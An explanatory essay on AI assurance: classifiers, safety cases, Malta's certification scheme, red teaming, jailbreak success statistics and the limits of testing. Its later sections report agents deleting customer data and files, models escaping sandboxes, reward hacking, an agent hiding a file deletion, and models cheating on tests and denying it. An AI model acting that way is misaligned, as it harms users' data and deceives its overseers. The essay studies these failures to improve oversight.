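# Technology-Enabled Assurance as a Means of Containing the Misuse of AI

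## What is technology-enabled assurance, and what is it meant to contain?

Technology-enabled assurance is the use of technical tools to gather evidence about an artificial intelligence (AI) system, check that evidence, or trigger a response when it shows a problem. The tools include automated tests that developers run before releasing a system, monitors that watch it in use, and hidden marks that identify an image as AI-made. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) traces the word "assurance" to accountancy and defines it as "measuring, evaluating and communicating something" about a system, a product or an organisation.

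Interest in such tools has grown because developers cannot stop every harmful use of AI in advance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, predicts that existing measures will fail to prevent some incidents. That leaves the more modest aim of containment, which means lowering the chance or scale of harm once misuse or a dangerous malfunction has become possible.

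### A chatbot and its filter

An AI chatbot runs on a model, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. The developer sets the weights by training the model on large amounts of text. Under hosted access, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, and users send requests and receive answers over the internet. Other developers publish their weights for anyone to download, so users can run and alter their own copies of these open-weight models. The developer cannot recall those copies, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that users can more easily remove the safeguards and run the copies where nobody is monitoring.

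The company has reason to fear that someone will ask its chatbot for help with a weapon. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. So the company installs a filter called a classifier, a separate program that reads requests, scores how likely each is to concern weapons, and blocks any that score above a threshold.

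A filter can block a harmless request, such as a chemistry student's homework question (a false alarm), or let through a real request for weapons help (a missed case). The company can move the filter's threshold to reduce one kind of error, but this increases the other. Because harmful requests are rare, even an accurate filter can flag mostly innocent ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 requests in a million seek weapons help, and that the filter catches 95 percent of those while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the rest. It then flags 95 harmful requests and 9,999 innocent ones. An employee reviewing the flagged requests will find nothing wrong with about 99 in 100, and five harmful requests still get through.

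### A claim, evidence and a judgement

The filter blocks requests, but an outsider has no reason to believe it works just because it exists. Assurance provides a reason, and it has three parts. First, the company makes a claim, such as that the filter stops at least 95 of every 100 requests for weapons help. Second, the company offers evidence, for example that testers sent 1,000 such requests and the filter stopped 970. Third, somebody has to judge whether the evidence supports the claim, including whether the testers wrote the way a determined attacker would and whether the filter they tested is the one now running.

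Safety engineers use much the same idea. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) gives a standard definition, in which assurance means having good reason to believe that a system meets a claim or will meet it. A safety case is a document in which a developer sets out the whole chain of reasoning, from a top-level claim about safety down to the individual test results.

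The result depends on which part is missing. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), a claim without evidence gives confidence with no basis, while evidence without a claim leads to unfocused testing that satisfies a procedure but informs nobody. The paper's main concern is a third failure, in which claim and evidence are both present but no sound argument connects them. For example, the chatbot company's testers might make every request bluntly, in a single message. But *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that real users can sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. A score of 970 out of 1,000 on blunt requests would then be accurate but would only weakly support the company's claim.

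Tools can take over much of this work. A script can send the test requests and count the refusals every night. A log built to reveal tampering can preserve a record of what the filter did, and a monitor can suspend an account without waiting for an employee to act. People still make the judgements, either case by case or by setting a rule beforehand for the machine to apply.

### Safeguard, audit and regulation

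The filter is a safeguard, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as a technical measure or process designed to prevent AI systems from causing harm. Assurance is the evidence about the filter. A company may have an excellent filter that nobody has tested, or thorough tests that prove its filter is useless. The same software can also serve both purposes, since a filter that records what it blocks produces evidence.

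An audit is a systematic examination, by a qualified party, of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. In the example, an auditor might visit the company, confirm that the filter was switched on for every user, as the company's policy requires, and write a report. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, distinguish audits from assurance. Audits examine outcomes, mostly after a system is in use, to find faults. Assurance also covers how people built the system, continues throughout its life and is meant to improve it. On this view, an audit is one large element of assurance.

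Usage of "audit" and "assurance" is not settled. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" for what they call "assurance", and the audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would examine a company's internal processes and include continuous monitoring. The UK government's usage is the simplest. It lists the compliance audit as one of several assurance techniques, along with risk assessment and formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets a requirement).

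Regulation is also distinct from assurance. A law might require every public chatbot to refuse weapons help and fine companies whose chatbots do not. Assurance can show whether a company complies, but it cannot create the duty or levy the fine. Brundage and colleagues describe three needs: standards for what counts as safe enough, incentives for companies to follow them, and evidence that companies do. Auditing meets the third need, so they say it complements regulation rather than replacing it. Assurance can also exist without such a law. *Mind the Gap*, a paper from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, observes that governments already rely on assurance to govern AI, whether or not they plan to regulate it.

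### Misuse and dangerous operation

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. For example, a fraudster might have a chatbot write a thousand letters, each in the name of the recipient's own bank. The chatbot does what the user asked, and the fault lies in the user's purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that harm from misuse is well documented for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images, but systematic data on how common or severe it is remain scarce. It also reports that criminal groups and state-linked attackers actively use general-purpose AI in their cyber operations.

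Dangerous operation causes harm that nobody intends, through how the system runs or how people run it. The clearest recent cases involve AI agents, systems that act in the world with limited human oversight, for instance by running commands on a computer. In April 2026 Jer Crane, the founder of the company PocketOS, wrote that a coding agent had wiped out three months of customer data in nine seconds. Crane blamed the coding tool Cursor and the model Claude Opus, but commenters online mostly blamed Crane, according to *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026). The case is dangerous operation whoever was at fault, because the term covers both an agent that deletes the wrong thing and an owner who gave it the power to do so.

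The distinction affects how a check should be designed. A fraudster blocked by the filter will reword the request, open a new account or move to a downloaded model. An agent that breaks something by mistake usually doesn't try to get around the check, so a simpler one may catch it. This contrast is less sharp than it was because, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models now more often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in evaluations.

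The same work puts effects on employment and on people's capacity to think for themselves under a separate heading, systemic risks, which filters and logs do little to contain.

### Four ways to offset a harm

A tool can prevent the harmful act, as when the chatbot's filter blocks a request or a permission system stops an agent from deleting a live database. Such a tool is a safeguard, and assurance is the evidence that it works.

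If prevention fails, a tool can still detect misuse. Suppose a user asks forty questions that are each harmless alone, but whose answers together amount to instructions for a weapon. A filter that scores one message at a time will probably pass them all, while a monitor that checks the account's whole history might detect the pattern.

The third function, identification, establishes who was responsible, which detection does not. The company needs account records, logs, or marks in the content that link it to a particular model. Identification supports punishment and may deter some people, but it does not repair the harm.

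The last possibility is to limit or reverse the damage by stopping an agent partway through its task, closing an account, warning the intended victims or restoring files from a backup. *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats this as part of a society's resilience, its ability to absorb shocks and recover from them. Resilience also requires stronger infrastructure and institutions that can respond to new threats.

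The value of each function depends on the harm. A good backup undoes most of the damage from a wiped database, even if nobody notices the loss until the next morning. But nobody can restore a victim's privacy once an intimate image has spread, or bring back people killed by a weapon. For harms like these, nearly all the value lies in acting early. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safeguards have been applied.

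### Two origins

The idea comes partly from security research. In February 2018, Brundage, Avin and colleagues published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, whose forecasts grew out of a workshop at Oxford the year before. They considered only intentional harm. They expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper, which would increase the number of attackers and the range of targets. They also expected new kinds of attack, and thought that attacks in general would become more effective, more finely targeted and harder to trace.

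They recommended that policymakers work closely with technical researchers, that researchers take the harmful uses of their own work seriously, that the field adopt good practice from areas such as computer security, and that a wider range of experts join the discussion. They also listed topics for further study, which cover much of the present toolkit: red teaming (having people or programs try to make a system fail), formal verification, secure hardware, central control over access to models, and monitoring of the resources that AI depends on.

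The other root is commercial and administrative. The British government has encouraged an assurance industry since 2021, and its 2024 guide presents assurance as a way to help consumers trust products, firms invest with confidence and regulators monitor compliance. Malta had by then built a certification scheme. In *A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Ellul, McCarthy and colleagues (2021) said they believed it was the first national framework of its kind. Britain's technology ministry, DSIT, has since turned to the quality of outside assessors in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*.

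Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways (2024), in *Assuring growth*, a briefing for the Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, gave the tools themselves a collective name. They took the term "AI assurance technology" from a report by Juniper Ventures and applied it to the software, hardware and services that help organisations manage risks from AI. They sorted these into five areas. Two of them, techniques for aligning a system with its developers' goals and security for AI systems and their hardware, mostly concern making the system itself sound. The other three bear more directly on containment:

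- auditing tools, such as automated attacks that probe a model for harmful behaviour;
- risk-management tools, such as software that tracks a model's inputs and decisions, controlled access to its weights, and systems for handling incidents;
- authentication tools, such as watermarks in AI-made media and identity tags for AI agents.

The briefing also repeats a forecast that the market for such technology would grow from $1.6 billion in 2023 to $276 billion in 2030. A forecast of demand has no bearing on whether the tools work, and the briefing says that the technologies did not yet exist at scale.

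The two roots differ in whether anyone is expected to try to defeat the checks. A bias audit, one of the standard techniques in the British guide, checks whether a system treats people fairly, and usually nobody is trying to defeat it. The security researchers had attackers in mind from the start. To contain misuse, assurance methods that were developed largely without attackers in mind have to work against them.

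### The case for containment

The argument that technical assurance can contain AI misuse and dangerous operation rests on four premises. Their wording is reconstructed from the literature, not quoted from any one author. This section only states the premises, and later sections test them.

1. Rules alone will not stop all misuse. Some people break laws and terms of service on purpose, so something besides the rule has to stand between them and the harm.
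2. Misuse and dangerous operation leave traces that tools can check. A trace might be the text of a request, the list of commands that an agent ran, or a mark in an image.
3. The check comes before the harm is irreversible. It need not come before the act, provided that someone can still halt or undo the damage.
4. Someone has the authority and the incentive to act on the result. This may be the developer, a customer, an insurer or a public body.

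The argument works only if all four premises hold for the same harm. In the example, a user asks the hosted chatbot for weapons help although the law forbids it. The request passes through the company's servers, where the filter reads it before any answer goes out. The company can refuse and close the account, and it has a reputation to protect. If the user runs a downloaded model at home instead, the first premise still holds, but each of the other three needs a separate argument. The third premise also sets a deadline, which varies widely. Someone assembling a weapon may need months. The agent at PocketOS, by Crane's account, needed nine seconds. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes another coding agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

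## What does a complete assurance system look like?

In 2018 Malta created a technology regulator, the Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA). It started with blockchain software, and in October 2019 it published draft rules for certifying AI systems. The scheme combines a written claim, an outside check, a live monitor, a log and a person with the power to stop the system. These are most of the elements needed to make the case for containment. The fullest account is the 2021 paper by Ellul and colleagues. Three of its six authors held senior posts at the MDIA and two worked for the accountancy firm KPMG. They describe their own design and offer no data on how well it worked.

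### The five parts

The operator of an AI system begins by writing a blueprint, a document that states what the system is for, how it works and what its limits are. MDIA's *AI Innovative Technology Arrangement Guidelines* (2019) list what it must cover, including the system's input data, its algorithm, the accuracy of its results and how it reacts to unexpected inputs. The operator must disclose, in plain English, the parts that matter to users. If the system later behaves differently from that description, the English text legally prevails over the code, so the operator cannot defend itself by showing that the code ran as written.

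The blueprint is the claim that a systems auditor tests. The MDIA first vets the operator's documents and the people behind the company, including anyone who holds more than a quarter of the shares. If the MDIA is satisfied, the operator hires and pays an auditor from the authority's approved list. The auditor must be independent of the operator, and the MDIA checks that the auditor has the skills for this system. The auditor reads the code to see whether it does what the blueprint describes, examines how the company develops and runs the system, and reports its findings. The MDIA makes the final decision.

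Ellul and colleagues acknowledge that reading the code cannot reveal every problem. A learning system with faultless code can still behave wrongly if its training data were biased or insufficient, and with many techniques nobody can tell from the code what the system has learned. The other parts of the scheme therefore deal with the system in use.

The harness is software that compares the system's inputs and outputs with boundaries declared in the blueprint. When an output falls outside them, the harness responds as the blueprint specifies and records the anomaly in the log. The harness is an early and rather general version of the monitors that AI companies now run. An operator may leave the harness out, but must justify the omission and explain how else it will monitor and contain the system.

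The log, called the forensic node, is kept separately from the harness and stores in real time the inputs, outputs and any data that help explain how one led to the other. The node only records and plays no part in the harness's judgements, so an investigator can use the record to check whether the harness worked properly.

The last element is the technical administrator, a person or firm registered with the MDIA. The operator must have one at all times. The administrator must step in when the system causes a user material loss or when there is a material breach of the law. This can mean halting the system or restoring an earlier model, so the operator needs to keep regular snapshots of the model. The administrator may be the operator's own employee, which is a weakness because the person responsible for halting a profitable system could be on the operator's payroll. The MDIA can intervene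 if the administrator fails to act and has no good reason.

The MDIA can also relax this requirement where the technology makes intervention difficult. The certificate must then state that the system does not fully meet the requirement, and the operator must tell users in the terms of service. The exception probably stems partly from the scheme's origins in blockchain, where a running program may be impossible to stop. Still, it allows the authority to certify a system that lacks an adequate way to stop it.

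### Two kinds of audit

A Type 1 audit examines the design and whether the software works correctly. It applies to systems that are not yet live or have run for less than six months. A Type 2 audit uses live data and operating records to determine whether the controls worked over a period. Under the 2019 guidelines, a new system has a Type 1 audit before certification, its first Type 2 audit about six months after launch, and another Type 2 audit every year after that. The certificate lasts two years, and the operator must apply for renewal three months before it expires.

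Ellul and colleagues give a slightly different rule, which requires a follow-up audit at each two-year renewal and after every material change. The guidelines set a stricter audit schedule but are more lenient about changes. An operator that alters audited software can notify the authority instead of having a new audit, if the auditor confirms that the last opinion still holds and the administrator agrees. The definition of a material change also includes data and training sets. Read literally, it would cover every update of a model that keeps learning from live data.

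### A lender whose model drifts

Suppose that a bank lends through an automated system. The model predicts who will repay, decides each application without a human, and retrains every month on how earlier loans turned out. The law forbids the bank to discriminate by sex. (The case and its figures are invented.)

The bank's blueprint lists the model's inputs as income, debts, employment record and repayment history, but not sex. It also sets a boundary of five percentage points on the gap between men's and women's approval rates, measured over any thirty days among applicants with similar incomes and debts. In the Type 1 audit, the auditor confirms that the model does not receive the applicant's sex, that the harness calculates the gap correctly, and that the bank keeps a snapshot of each month's model. In tests, the model approves 72 percent of the men and 71 percent of the women, and the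 MDIA issues the certificate.

In the fifth month the retrained model starts to give more weight to gaps in employment, which women more often have because of maternity leave. Nobody has changed the code, and an auditor who read it again would find nothing wrong. The first Type 2 audit, in month six, finds a gap of three points, which is within the boundary, but in month seven the gap exceeds five points.

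The harness now detects the problem. It sends every refusal to a human loan officer, as the blueprint prescribes, and alerts the technical administrator, who halts automated lending and restores the model from month four. The forensic node shows that the problem began with the fifth month's retraining and lists the women the model has refused since. The bank can reconsider their applications, which will help some of them, but not those who have already lost the house they wanted to buy.

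Finding the problem depended on one line in the blueprint, which called for comparing decisions across groups. No single refusal looked wrong, so a harness that checked decisions one at a time would have passed them all. The comparison also requires the bank to record applicants' sex, which a cautious bank may have avoided doing for fear of discriminating. Without the comparison, the next good chance to find the problem would be the second Type 2 audit, a year after the first.

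### A fraudster with a certified tool

Suppose a certified writing assistant drafts business letters for small firms. A customer asks it for a thousand letters telling a building company's clients that it has changed banks and giving them a new account number. The customer has no connection with the company, and the new account is his own.

The assistant drafted business letters, as its blueprint describes. The auditor found that the code matched the blueprint, and a Type 2 audit would find every control working. The harness detects nothing out of bounds either, because an honest firm that had changed banks would send the same letter. If the blueprint had included a cap on near-identical letters, it might have caught this customer, but the cap would also obstruct honest firms with many clients, and the fraudster could avoid it by spreading his requests over ten accounts.

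The forensic node logs every request but does not flag any of them as fraud. When a victim later goes to the police, investigators can use the log to trace the letters to an account, though the money may be gone by then.

The technical administrator can intervene when a user suffers a loss or when the law is broken. The victims here are not users, so the first condition is not met. Ellul and colleagues illustrate the second with a breach by the system itself, but here the customer broke the law. The wording in the guidelines is broader than that example, so an administrator who learned of the fraud might well have to act. However, halting the assistant would cut off every honest customer, and going back to an earlier model would not help because it would write the same letters. Closing the customer's account would do more good than either.

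The two cases have different outcomes because the scheme checks a system against its own description. Drift is a departure from that description, but this fraud was not. The obvious fix is to include foreseeable misuse in the blueprint, so that the auditor can test for it and the harness can enforce rules against it. The guidelines allow this, since they include questions about failure modes and require the operator to show how the system will comply with laws such as those against money laundering. A bank would therefore have to consider criminal customers, but the maker of a writing assistant might not.

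The repair becomes harder as a system becomes more general. Ellul and colleagues confine their paper to narrow AI, meaning systems that perform particular tasks, and leave general AI to future work, reasoning that it did not exist in 2021. Whether or not today's chatbots count as general AI, they accept almost any task a user can describe. A blueprint for a chatbot could hardly state its purpose more precisely than "follows instructions", so an auditor would have little to check.

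### Voluntary unless a regulator insists

Certification is voluntary unless another law or regulator requires it for a sector or activity. Ellul and colleagues defend this rule on the grounds that the harm lies in the activity rather than the technology. Credit scoring discriminated when people did it by hand, and in 1974 the US Congress banned discrimination by gender or marital status in lending. That ban applies whether a bank uses AI, a spreadsheet or a loan officer. A law about AI first has to define AI, and will either miss similar software or burden systems that need no regulator, such as one that learns a household's sleeping habits to save energy. They also worry that a general certification requirement would stifle innovation. Because expertise is scarce, they would have one technology regulator serve the authorities for finance, health and other sectors.

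Malta has used the power to compel audits. By 2019, its financial regulator required MDIA audits in the cryptocurrency sector (The Malta Independent, *BDO Malta granted Systems Auditor licence by the MDIA*, 2019). Its health authority also required one for the national COVID-19 tracing app.

Operators with the most to hide have the least reason to join a voluntary scheme. A lender that suspects its model of discriminating can stay out, which saves the audit fee and avoids creating a log that the authorities may later ask to read. A missing certificate would make customers suspicious only if certificates were common, and there is no evidence that they became common enough in Malta.

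Making assurance mandatory by sector suits the lender, since banking has a regulator with strong reason to require it, but not the writing assistant, which belongs to no single sector. Ellul and colleagues find the same difficulty with large social media platforms, which may look harmless yet affect a whole society, and they acknowledge that they have no answer to who should impose the duty. A fraudster who builds his own tool will not apply for assurance.

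### What became of the scheme

The number of certified AI systems does not appear to be public. Ellul and colleagues give no figure, and MDIA's *Recognitions* page describes the kinds of recognition on offer but not how many have been granted. The number of auditors offers a hint. The MDIA once announced its fifth certified systems auditor, but by mid-2026 its *System Auditors* page listed only one, RNG Labs International. Weak demand for audits would explain the decline, though firms may have left for other reasons.

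The authority reviewed the original scheme and then consulted on a more risk-based approach, according to OECD's *Global AI Initiative Database*. The result was MDIA's *Technology Assessment Recognition Framework* (TARF), published in December 2023, before the EU AI Act. TARF has four levels: a self-assessment, a supervised trial known as a sandbox, a review by a technical expert, and a full audit.

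The top level is closest to the old certificate, but it lasts one year instead of two. Every level above self-assessment still requires tamper-proof logging unless the MDIA grants an exemption. A technical administrator is now required only where the MDIA specifically asks for one. In the lending example, the bank would still have its record of the drift but might have nobody with a registered duty to switch the model off. The MDIA also warns that its recognition does not guarantee that a product will not fail.

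Soon after becoming head of the MDIA, Kenneth Brincat told Camilleri Clarke in *Malta at the forefront of technology certification* that certification was not mandatory, but that EU policy might change this. The EU AI Act has since introduced compulsory duties for some systems, but it left the Maltese scheme in place alongside them. The MDIA's *Legislation* page still describes certification as voluntary. Applicants must now state in their blueprint whether the Act classes their system as high-risk. The MDIA also leads Malta's implementation of the Act.

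TARF was still open to applicants in April 2026. That month the authority recognised an AI pilot project for utilities at Malta's environment ministry, after the project had completed the sandbox level. MDIA's *Mark of Credit* (2026) covers data privacy and security, change management, organisational structures and alignment with Malta's ethical AI framework. It expires at the end of the year and, under its terms, is not a licence to operate.

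## What can testing before release show?

Malta's auditors checked a system against its operator's own description, but a chatbot's description would give them very little to check. Developers of general-purpose models start instead from a harm they fear, such as a novice building a biological weapon. Before release, they ask whether the model could give serious help with it and, if so, whether the safeguards prevent the model from giving that help.

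Safeguard tests can give different results for two products built on the same model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model offered under two names. Fable has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organisations must apply to use it. A test of what the model knows applies to both products, but their safeguards have to be tested separately.

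### Could the model help?

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's method for answering the first question, since letting an amateur build a weapon would be unethical. Testers use proxy tasks, which are safe tasks that a model should do well only if it has the dangerous ability. The simplest is a multiple-choice exam on a relevant area of science. Testers can also ask open questions and have experts grade the answers, or have the model work as an agent through activities that a real plot would involve.

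A model's good exam result does not show whether it would help a person who knows little. A human uplift trial tests this directly by giving one group a difficult task and the model's help, and a comparison group the same task with only the tools that were already available, such as a search engine. In an invented example, 12 of 40 people with the model finish a harmless laboratory exercise, compared with 8 of 40 without it. The model accounts for at most the difference of 10 percentage points, and with groups this small, chance alone could easily explain it.

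Low scores are hard to interpret because testers may not have drawn out the model's full capabilities. Shah and colleagues cite a project that raised a model's results on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times, partly by giving it tools and letting it reason step by step. They therefore want testers to use a version without safeguards and try about as hard as a motivated attacker would. How much effort is enough remains an open question, since further improvement is always possible.

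The pass mark is also a matter of judgement. To apply a threshold such as "meaningfully helps an amateur", somebody must decide which weapons count and how much help is meaningful. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a report on tests published with the models on 1 September, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

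Three weeks later Anthropic reached the same verdict on Claude Opus 5.5. The model's *System Card* (2026) explains that it still had several of the weaknesses that had counted against Mythos 5.1.

METR (2026), an outside group that tests AI models, thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, but was not certain. It based this judgment on access to an early version and on information that Anthropic supplied.

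If a model fails the proxy tasks despite a serious effort, the developer can argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous, which Shah and colleagues call an inability safety case. Anthropic could not make that argument about known weapons, so for its public models it has to rely on the safeguards.

### Do the safeguards hold?

Red teamers try to get the dangerous help that the safeguards are supposed to withhold. Shah and colleagues propose a four-step procedure. First, the developer writes down its argument for why the safeguards should be sufficient. The testers then pick an assumption on which the argument depends, for instance that a classifier will detect any request about a particular stage of weapons work. Next, they search for cases in which the assumption fails. If they find any, the developer decides whether the argument still holds or the safeguards need more work.

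A real attacker may spend far longer than a paid tester trying to get past the safeguards. Shah and colleagues would compensate by telling the red team exactly how the safeguards work, or by loosening them during the test. They also want the red team to be separate from the people who built the defences, who may overlook the same weaknesses in testing that they overlooked in design.

Counting refusals is a poor way to score the results, because a model can appear to comply while giving a useless answer. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses a scale from 0 for an answer that is no help to 1 for an answer as helpful as the model would give with its safeguards removed. Scoring an answer this way requires knowledge of the subject.

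### From test results to a safety case

A developer cannot decide whether to release a model from a test score alone. Clymer and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, show how to get from a score to a decision, using a hypothetical developer and illustrative numbers. The developer has to show that its assistant, with safeguards, does not raise the expected harm above a chosen threshold, such as a number of deaths a year.

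First, experts write a set of requests representing what a novice would need to ask to cause the harm. Red teamers then try to get each request answered while the developer records how long they take. The result for each red teamer is a curve of requests answered against hours spent.

Account bans would interrupt the red teamers' work, so the developer measures the effect of bans separately. When a red teamer would have been banned, the developer tells them, adds time to their score, and lets them continue. A second team tries to open new accounts to find out how much time to add.

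The developer then has to turn hours into harm. Clymer and colleagues use this formula for the expected harm in a year:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of serious attempts a year and *D* is the damage from a successful one. *f(t)* describes how much time would-be attackers are willing to spend, and *p(t)* is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*. The integral is therefore the average chance of success per attempt. The developer calculates R without its assistant and again with the safeguarded assistant, and the difference is the harm the release would add.

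Safeguards lower R by making the same progress take longer. As an invented example, suppose that a novice needs 300 answers and could get ten a day from an unprotected model, so getting them all would take 30 days. The red team's curves suggest that getting past the safeguards would add 90 days. If half of all would-be attackers would persist for 30 days but only one in twenty for 120, the safeguards would reduce the number who get all their answers by 90%. If the red teamers are better at getting past safeguards than novices would be, this estimate understates the safeguards' effect.

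Safeguards can also fail after release, when many more people are looking for gaps. The hypothetical developer therefore keeps a red team testing them and promises to correct any dangerous weakening within a month, by restricting access if necessary. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if the safeguards failed suddenly and completely. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because attackers needed time to make use of the failure. There would be no such delay for harms that take days or need only a few requests, such as a fraud that depends on one convincing letter. They leave such cases as an open problem.

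The finished safety case rests on three main claims. The first is that the assistant adds serious risk only through the route that the experts studied. The second is that the risk on that route stays below the threshold while the safeguards and promises are in force, and the third is that the developer will keep them in force. The second claim depends on smaller ones, for example that the tested safeguards are no stronger than those in use, and that the model behaves in the test as it will afterwards.

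Much of the underlying evidence is expert judgement, and some is the developer's own commitment, so the formula's result looks more precise than its inputs. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with very uncertain parameters, though they think it is generally better than having no model. Using cautious estimates for every uncertain input does not fully solve the problem, because a developer that overestimates the danger each time will raise false alarms. Shah and colleagues write that red teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this to overall risk needs more research.

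Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) already uses something like this structure. Its section on models that act against their developer's intentions sets out eight numbered claims, with headings that grade the risk in words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely".

### What 10,000 clean trials prove

If testers draw 10,000 requests at random from a chatbot's real traffic and find no harmful answers, they can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 3 in 10,000. When the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of finding no harmful answers is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3 in 10,000.

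A service that answers a billion requests a day could fail 300,000 times a day and still be within the bound. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the test cannot show that. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take about three billion trials without a failure. A single failure in the original 10,000 trials would raise the bound to almost 5 in 10,000.

The calculation also assumes that future requests will resemble the sample, but attackers deliberately depart from it, changing refused requests until one works. A wording that defeats the safeguards may be so rare in ordinary traffic that no random sample would contain it, and the 95 percent bound does not rule it out because it covers only the average request. Once somebody finds and shares that wording, anyone can use it repeatedly.

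Training has not removed this weakness. Shah and colleagues note that researchers have written more than 9,000 papers on the problem in image classifiers over a decade, yet an attacker with full access to a classifier can still easily fool it. They doubt that developers can make language models completely robust either.

Attackers are much more likely to succeed if they can try repeatedly. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) collected developers' own figures for major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. The tests used prompt injections, inputs designed to get round a model's safeguards. Success rates fell over the period, but attackers who had ten tries still succeeded about half the time. If the tries were independent, a success rate of only 7 percent per try would produce that result.

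More recent figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026. For 54 models, it gives the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical or biological weapons will get past the safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has rates of 1.4 percent for chemical weapons and 2.9 percent for biological weapons, compared with 5.7 and 6.2 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

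At a success rate of 1.4 percent per attempt, an attacker would have a 13 percent chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts, and a 76 percent chance in a hundred. Real attempts are not independent. Some requests may never succeed however often someone repeats them, and a company may close the account long before the hundredth try, but a skilled attacker also learns from each refusal.

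Skill made a large difference in the public contest that Gray Swan held from 16 to 27 November 2026. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 2.8 percent of the messages broke a safeguard. Only 1,179 participants succeeded, but they averaged more than 130 successes each. The 2.8 percent rate is therefore a poor guide to both the typical participant, who never succeeded, and the successful ones, whom a developer should worry about. Success rates also varied by model, from 0.3 percent for the most resistant to 11.4 percent for the least.

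Anthropic's September system cards report that the company found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards with very serious consequences, for either Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. How reassuring this is depends on how hard people looked for one. As a precaution, Anthropic set the cyber filters on both models to block more than they strictly needed to, so they also refuse some harmless requests.

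The Opus 5.5 card also shows why it matters which parts of a system testers examine. Anthropic tested the model as an agent without the extra safeguards it has in production, and it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Because customers use the model with those safeguards on, the result is not the product's failure rate, but it shows how much depends on the filters that run while the model is in use.

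### Tests for dangerous operation

Accidents require a different test, in which testers ask for nothing harmful and watch what an agent does by itself. One version uses a sandbox, a closed environment that is supposed to keep the agent away from real systems. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was less prone than earlier models to leave its sandbox in controlled tests (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). This result compares models under test conditions, so a customer cannot tell from it how often Mythos 5.2 would escape from a sandbox in real use.

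Gray Swan's tracker covers a broader kind of misconduct called reward hacking, in which an agent appears to complete a task by taking a shortcut that defeats the task's purpose. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and the testers run every variant five times. In one scenario, the agent must free up storage space that several teams share. One agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

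GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, the lowest rate. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1 percent, Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Google's newer models cheated much less often, at 8.0 percent for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 percent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, so a customer cannot judge one model by another from the same company.

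Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them, which makes the scores more credible. But 25 scenarios are a small sample of the work that people give to agents. Running each variant five times shows whether an agent behaves consistently in those scenarios, but not how it would behave in others. Results can also be worse on other tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026 and found that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

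### Why testing alone is not enough

A failure rate of 0.8 percent is the best score on Gray Swan's list, but it would be intolerable in an aircraft. Commercial aviation accepts about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* why testing alone could not establish such a rate. If all we know about a system is that it has run for some number of hours without failing, the chance that it will run that long again without failing is only about even. Demonstrating a billion hours would therefore take about a billion hours of testing, which is 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once.

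Testing can prove more modest claims, but this is harder than it looks. To show a failure rate of one in a thousand, testers must still reproduce the real conditions of use, sample them accurately and judge every result correctly. They must also show that the future will resemble the past, which may not be true after a software update.

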